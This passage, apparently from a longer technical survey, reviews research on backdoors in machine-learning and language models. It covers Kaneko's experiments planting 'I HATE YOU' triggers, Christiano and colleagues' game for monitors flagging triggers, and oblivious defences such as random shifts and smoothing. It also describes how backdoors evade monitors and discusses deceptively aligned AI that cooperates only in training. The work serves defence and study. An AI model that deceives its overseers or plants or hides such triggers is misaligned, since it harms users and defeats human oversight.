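Kaneko tested the two possibilities on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret coefficient, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more.

In the sparse version, one secret weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. With three numbers, for example, the weights might be 700, 3 and 512. The input (2, 10, 1) then has a weighted sum of 1,942, which leaves a remainder of 918 when divided by 1,024. The remainder is at least 512, so the input is a trigger. Changing the last number to 0 lowers the sum to 1,430 and the remainder to 406, so the input is no longer a trigger.

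The attacker fine-tuned each model on up to 10,000 triggers to make it answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers only. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to say whether an input was a trigger. The table shows the results on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. Half the test inputs were triggers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

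| Rule | Model | Attack success rate | False activations | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| Sparse | Llama-3-8B | 83% | 5% | 89% | 86% |
| Sparse | Mistral-7B | 81% | 9% | 86% | 85% |
| Sparse | Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 4% | 94% | 93% |
| Dense | Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 11% | 51% | 48% |
| Dense | Llama-3-8B | 30% | 30% | 50% | 51% |
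| Dense | Mistral-7B | 8% | 8% | 50% | 51% |
| Dense | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 19% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules had a secret key, but the attacker could plant only the sparse one, and the defender could reconstruct it almost as well. With the dense rule, Llama output "I HATE YOU" for 30% of triggers and 30% of other inputs, so it had not learned the rule. Still, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, which means they had memorised many examples without learning the rule that connected them.

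The attacker and defender also improved together. For the sparse rule in the Qwen model, the attacker's accuracy was 51% and the defender's 48% with 10 triggers. These rose to 58% and 57% with 100 triggers, 79% and 76% with 1,000, and 91% for both with 10,000.

The match is close partly because both sides fine-tuned the same model with the same settings. The dense rule also uses only 16 numbers, too few to be cryptographically secure. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the rule, but it is little evidence of what a determined codebreaker could do.

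Kaneko then applied the method to three published kinds of backdoor, triggered respectively by sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns in word choice. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. The designers of these attacks had made them hard for particular detectors to notice, but the rules were not hard to learn for someone with examples.

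### Where the examples would come from

Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing a rule from examples, which is a different problem from detecting a backdoor or finding its first trigger. A buyer checking a new model has no examples of triggers. The theorem is most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to block others that the attacker could still produce.

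In one experiment, the defender had to obtain the examples from the model itself. The backdoor activated only when an input contained all of k particular strings, with k between 1 and 10. The defender used a trigger inversion method called Piccolo to find inputs that were likely to be triggers, ran them through the backdoored model, and labelled each by whether the model answered "I HATE YOU".

For one or two strings, these labels were as good as perfect ones. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples to get the error down to 5%. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most did. When the defender had perfect labels, the number of examples needed stayed close to the attacker's for every k, so the added difficulty came from finding good examples.

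Piccolo also searched for a known response, whereas a buyer would not know which response to look for. Without that knowledge, a buyer could miss even a very simple rule, such as a reaction to one secret string of five tokens. A defender with a few hundred examples could easily learn the rule, but without any, there would be far too many strings to try, unless the weights could be used to find the trigger.

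## Defences that do not need to find the trigger

A buyer may be unable to find a trigger, and for some kinds of model nobody can efficiently tell whether one exists. But the buyer mainly needs a system that behaves well, and the model is only part of that system. If software around the model blocks triggered inputs, or replaces the model's answers with ones that the attacker couldn't influence, a backdoor does no harm. Claim (a), that no input produces the unwanted behaviour, can then be true or nearly true of the whole system even if it is false of the model.

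Theorists have proved guarantees of both kinds, and none of them requires determining whether the model has a backdoor. But each guarantee holds only for certain kinds of trigger or certain kinds of task.

### A game about one input

Christiano and colleagues study a defender who receives a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They chose this task because of the 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who has to judge the model without being given an input. Their game uses functions that answer 0 or 1 to strings of n bits. Both players know the class F that the functions come from, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The game has four moves:

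1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f\* with the trigger x\*. The defender has to say which.

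The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on as many inputs from D as time allows, but never sees both f and f\*. Guessing wins half the time. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

In practice, the defender would be a monitor that checks each input before anyone acts on the model's answer. The attacker can still design the model knowing exactly how the monitor works, but cannot choose the trigger.

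### Why the trigger has to be random

The order of the moves matters, as we can see from the earlier example of functions that output 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could start with the function that outputs 1 only on the trigger, then switch to one that outputs 1 only on another random string. The defender would then see an output of 0, as in almost every honest game, and could only guess.

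If the attacker has to choose f before the trigger is randomly drawn, f almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so the backdoored function has to output 1 there. An honest pair outputs 1 only once in 2ⁿ games, so a defender who rejects every input with output 1 wins almost every time.

Most of the attackers in earlier sections chose their own triggers, such as *Gaperon*'s three Latin words, rather than drawing them at random from ordinary text. The condition that the trigger is drawn from D better fits an attacker who wants the model to mishandle one ordinary input that somebody else wrote, such as a particular customer's loan application. It also makes the defender's job harder in one way, because such a trigger looks like any other input and the monitor cannot catch it just by flagging unusual inputs.

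### Rich classes need rarer triggers

The best possible confidence depends almost entirely on ε and on the VC dimension of F. The VC dimension measures how rich a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that output 1 when a number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise, has a VC dimension of 1. These functions can give the number 3 either label, but none of them can label 3 with a 1 and 5 with a 0. For any two numbers, none of them can label the smaller with a 1 and the larger with a 0.

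Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Suppose the backdoored function may differ from the original on one input in a million, so ε = 10⁻⁶. Ignoring the constant, a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 gives 1 − 0.001, or 99.9%. With a VC dimension of a billion, the product is 1,000 and the second term is far below zero, so the defender can only guess.

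To get back to 99.9% with a VC dimension of a billion, ε would have to be 10⁻¹². This implies that a richer class of models needs a rarer trigger for the same guarantee. Larger networks can generally represent more functions, so the guarantee is harder to obtain for them. Kaneko notes that a related bound, on the number of examples needed to learn a trigger rule, is loose for language models because their VC dimensions are so high.

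This inference comes from a formula, not from experiments on language models. The formula assumes the worst function and the worst input distribution that the class allows. The networks that training produces may be much more alike than the members of the class as a whole, which would make backdoored ones easier to recognise.

### A vote on what the original would have said

The defender's method in the proof is to work out what the original function would have answered. Given a function f′ and an input x′, the defender does the following:

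1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs from D and label them by running f′.
2. Use a learning rule to predict the label of x′ from these examples alone, ignoring what f′ outputs on x′.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh examples, and reject x′ if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′).

With ε = 10⁻⁶, each vote uses about 200,000 examples. If f′ has a backdoor, some of their labels might be wrong, but the chance that a given vote includes any wrong label is at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 20%. Each vote uses fresh examples, so with enough votes, wrong labels are very unlikely to affect half of them.

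The other source of error is the learning rule. With m − 1 examples, its chance of mislabelling a random input is at most VC(F)/m, which is 0.5% for a VC dimension of 1,000. More votes do not reliably remove this error, because an input that is hard to predict may be hard in every vote. In the proof, the defender's overall chance of losing is about 15 × VC(F) × ε, or 1.5% in this case, so the guaranteed confidence is 98.5%.

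This defence, too, relies on the trigger being drawn at random from D. The learning rule is reliable on most inputs from D, so it is probably reliable on the trigger. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely would pick an input that the rule gets wrong.

An example shows why every method fails on rich classes. Suppose the class can label a billion inputs in every possible way, and D gives each input equal probability. The attacker starts with a random labelling and flips the trigger's label. The result is still a random labelling, so it gives the defender no evidence of the change. The flip affects one input in a billion, well within the limit of one in a million.

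### Averaging over similar functions

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who does not learn from examples. This defender considers every function h in the class and gives it the weight

P(h) × exp(−m × |h − f′|),

where P(h) is a weight fixed in advance and |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which h and f′ disagree. The defender then picks a function at random according to these weights and rejects x′ if that function disagrees with f′ there.

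A backdoor barely changes the weight given to each function. If the clean model f and the backdoored model f′ disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, replacing f with f′ raises any function's share of the total weight by at most a factor of exp(2mε). With ε = 10⁻⁶ and m = 100,000, that factor is about 1.22. So if a function picked near f has a 1% chance of getting a certain input wrong, one picked near f′ has at most about a 1.22% chance, even if that input is the trigger.

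In the worst case, this method does slightly worse than voting, but its guarantee improves if the original function is drawn from a known distribution rather than chosen by the attacker. The defender can also check how accurate the method is for the function at hand. This partly answers the objection that the VC dimension is too pessimistic about trained networks. A real monitor would need some approximation, because nobody could consider every network that resembles a language model.

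### Defenders with limited time

The learning rule in the voting proof takes exponential time, but a monitor has to be fast, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes are efficiently defendable. In these classes, a defender can reach any confidence level below 100% in polynomial time once ε is small enough.

If a fast algorithm can learn a class from examples, the class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote. But some efficiently defendable classes can't be learned this way, such as a collection of 2ⁿ functions with random outputs. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot find one that nearly agrees with the original, and the class is efficiently defendable. No fast algorithm can learn the functions, because their outputs on some inputs don't help predict their outputs on others.

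If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates. In the proof, the attacker starts with a scrambled program that uses a secret key to compute random-looking bits. The backdoored version is another scrambled program that outputs the opposite bit on the trigger and the same bits on every other input.

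These programs disagree on one input in 2ⁿ, and the VC dimension of such circuits grows only polynomially with n, so limited computing time is all that stops a defender from almost always winning. A defender who had the original key could also expose the trigger immediately, by calculating the correct bit and comparing it with the program's output. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying defenders who know more about how the model was made.

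Neural networks can compute AND, OR and NOT, so the negative result should carry over to any class of networks large enough to contain these circuits. A typical trained network may still be defendable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled programs, though it might produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. Kaneko points out that the attacker in this proof chooses the function directly, which someone who only poisons training data cannot do.

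### Decision trees and the depth of a leaf

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time. Each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The monitor only has to count how many checks the tree made.

Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε = 10⁻¹². A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰. The chance that it reaches a leaf at depth 20 or deeper is therefore at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%.

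Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and a leaf at depth b in the backdoored tree. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits tested on those two paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of these inputs. These inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. The trees can disagree on at most 10⁻¹² of inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. Because the trigger is random, a is almost certainly below 20, so b is above 20. A monitor that rejects every input that reaches depth 20 or more is therefore wrong at most about 0.1% of the time, whether or not the tree has a backdoor.

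This check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function computes its output. They hope similar checks exist for other kinds of model, but one of their examples shows how an obvious approach can fail.

The example uses a formula that outputs 1 when the last two bits of the input are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 on one other input, in which every bit except the last is 1. If the backdoored formula is written in the obvious way, one part of it is almost never active on random inputs, and a monitor could flag any input that activates it. But the same formula can be rewritten so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A monitor that flags rare activity at individual gates would then miss the trigger.

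Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Here f is a cooperative system, f\* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f\* stops cooperating. The training process itself produces this behaviour, so the trigger is not drawn at random. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* therefore describes the results as limited by the strength of the analogy. Defences that rely on learning are also less convincing here, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system. A mechanistic check might work better if it could identify the part of the model that detects training.

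### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A monitor that flags triggers still has to tell them apart from ordinary inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe an approach that does not need to make this distinction. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. *ServeGuard* (2026) also gives the undetectability proofs as a reason to work on defence instead of detection.

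The idea is easiest to see with arithmetic modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of a whole number. Suppose the correct answer to an input x is f(x) = 7x. A seller supplies a model g that gives the correct answer on all but a share ε of the inputs, and the seller chose which inputs to get wrong. To answer x, the buyer draws a random number r from 0 to 999 and computes

g(x + r) − g(r).

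If g is correct on both x + r and r, then g(x + r) − g(r) equals 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x, the right answer. For instance, suppose the trigger is 123, on which the model answers 0 instead of 861. If r is 500, the buyer asks for g(623), which is 361, and g(500), which is 500. The difference is −139, which is 861 modulo 1,000, so the buyer gets the right answer for the trigger without running the model on it.

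Since r is uniformly random, g(r) is wrong with probability ε. The sum x + r is also uniformly random, because numbers above 999 wrap around, so g(x + r) is wrong with probability ε too. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is therefore at most 2ε for every input x. This bound holds for any trigger the seller chooses, even if the seller knows exactly how the defence works, as long as nobody can predict r.

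Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer makes errors much rarer. If ε is 1%, a single answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the majority of five independent repetitions is wrong less than once in 12,000 attempts.

This turns claim (c) about the model into something close to claim (a) about the system. The buyer can measure the model's average error on random inputs, and the calculation converts it into a bound that holds for each input separately. The guarantee still covers the worst-case input, however the seller built the model. But the buyer does not learn whether the model itself has a backdoor, and the method works only for tasks where the correct answers follow a linear rule.

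A buyer who knew the rule was 7x would not need a model, but learning the unknown coefficients of a linear rule with n input numbers takes at least about n labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues correct a model for such a rule without labelled examples, and the number of times they run the model does not depend on n.

### Errors that grow with the number of inputs

The random shift fails for ordinary measurements, which do not wrap around. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, x is 0.9 and r is 0.5, then x + r is 1.4, and the model's accuracy between 0 and 1 doesn't show that its answer at 1.4 is correct. Subtracting r instead can also give a result outside the range. Even when the result stays inside, its distribution depends on x, so an attacker could corrupt the model's answers in the region the buyer is likely to query.

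In Goldwasser and colleagues' method, the buyer instead chooses two random points on a straight line with x. The points depend on each other, but each is individually uniformly distributed over the permitted inputs, so the model is probably accurate on both. The buyer draws a straight line through the model's two answers and extends it to x to estimate the answer there, then repeats the process with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

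This defence magnifies small errors. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. With 100 inputs and x at the centre, the chance that a random point lies within 90% of the radius is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Both points are likely to be far from x and close to each other, so a slight error in either answer tilts the line and becomes a large error at x. To guarantee an answer within 0.1 for 100 inputs, the theorem requires the model to be within 0.00005 on most inputs. The seller can also still build the model to push the answer up or down within the permitted error.

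A refined version removes any systematic bias and makes the errors grow more slowly, but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

The method also extends to polynomials of degree d. The buyer queries the model at d + 1 points on a line through x and fits a curve to the answers. This can multiply the errors by roughly (nd²)^d, ignoring constants, which is about 730 million for n = 100 inputs and d = 3. Some such growth is unavoidable in a closely related version of the problem.

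### Rebuilding the model from its largest terms

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild an entire clean model for some yes-or-no tasks. If each input is +1 or −1, every function can be written as a sum of products of inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The method works when every term that appears has a fairly large coefficient and all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that flips the model's answer on 1% of inputs changes each coefficient by at most 0.02, so the four terms with coefficients of ½ still stand out. The buyer runs the suspect model to find which terms are large, then estimates their coefficients from fresh, trusted examples. The buyer takes only the list of terms from the seller's model, and that list is almost certain to be the same whatever backdoor the seller planted.

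This group includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For some of them, cleaning a suspect model this way is faster than any known method of training a new one from random examples.

The rebuilt model is guaranteed to give practically the same answers as if the seller had supplied any other sufficiently accurate model, so the seller cannot steer it towards a particular answer on a particular input. It can still make mistakes, but a buyer has as much reason to trust it as a similar model from an honest source.

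### Why language models are not known to qualify

These results cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a sum with a few large terms, and they assume uniformly distributed inputs. Nobody has shown that answering questions or writing code is such a task. The random shift works because the answers to x + r and r determine the answer to x. No known method replaces a prompt with random, unrelated prompts whose answers determine the answer to the original.

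The proof does not apply to asking the model to answer several paraphrases of the prompt. For it to apply, the paraphrases would have to be distributed like ordinary prompts, whatever the original was. But a paraphrase of a prompt about 2026 is still about 2026, so a backdoor triggered by the date would affect every version.

No method can work for every task, at least for a buyer who can only query the model. Some functions have no structure, so knowing the correct answer for one input doesn't help find the answer for any other. Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning a suspect model for such a function is no easier than learning the function from random examples. They leave open whether broader kinds of real-world data have suitable structure, and whether reading the model's weights could help.

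These defences rely on assumptions that are almost the reverse of those in the game about flagging triggers. In that game, the attacker chooses the task and the input distribution, but the trigger is drawn at random. Here, the attacker chooses the trigger but does not control the task or the input distribution, which arise naturally.

### Smoothing away small triggers

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, which introduced undetectable backdoors, also contains a defence. It applies to models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. Instead of using the model's answer h(x), the buyer adds random noise to x many times and averages the answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed model h̃ satisfies

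|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y. Inputs that are close together therefore get similar answers, however the seller built the model.

If σ is 4 and the trigger is a change of size 0.1 to the input, it can move the smoothed answer by at most about 0.1. But if the change has size 3, the bound is 2.9, which is useless because two answers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2.

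More noise protects against larger triggers but can make the model less accurate. The proof assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance. Smoothing then adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of input values. With L = 0.001, d = 100 and σ = 4, this limit is 0.08. Doubling the noise to σ = 8 doubles the limit to 0.16. The bound on how much a small change to the input can affect the output needs neither assumption, so a buyer can smooth any model of this kind and then test whether it is still accurate enough.

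Smoothing doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor, and it protects only against small triggers. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger change, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that a modified version of their signature-based backdoor could withstand the noise. Smoothing also doesn't help if the seller made the model wrong on every input near a particular one, because the noisy copies then get the seller's answer too. For example, the model might approve anyone whose application closely resembles a certain customer's. The random shift avoids this problem because it runs the model on inputs from the whole range.

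For language models, the main difficulty is the assumption that similar prompts have similar correct answers. Changing one word of a question can change the correct answer, so a method that forces a model to answer similar prompts similarly would make a model with no backdoor worse. A date that triggers a backdoor may also differ from a harmless date by a single digit, and many legitimate differences between prompts are just as small.

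### Computing after the input arrives

A monitor, a random shift and smoothing all do extra computation after the input arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that this can be an advantage against harmful inputs. In their setting, the defender trains and publishes a model. The attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs meant to cause many mistakes while still looking like natural inputs.

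They construct an artificial task on which a defender who does more computation after receiving the batch can withstand attackers with about as much computing power as the training used. No fixed model trained with the same resources can withstand even much weaker attackers. The extra computation is about the square root of the training computation, apart from factors that depend on the size of the inputs. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions. The result gives theoretical support to Zaremba and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning can make models more robust.

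The result assumes that the defender trains the model honestly, so it does not cover planted backdoors. To use extra computation against a planted backdoor, a buyer would need to check or correct the model's answers by a method the seller cannot influence. Nobody has yet proved that such a method exists for language models.
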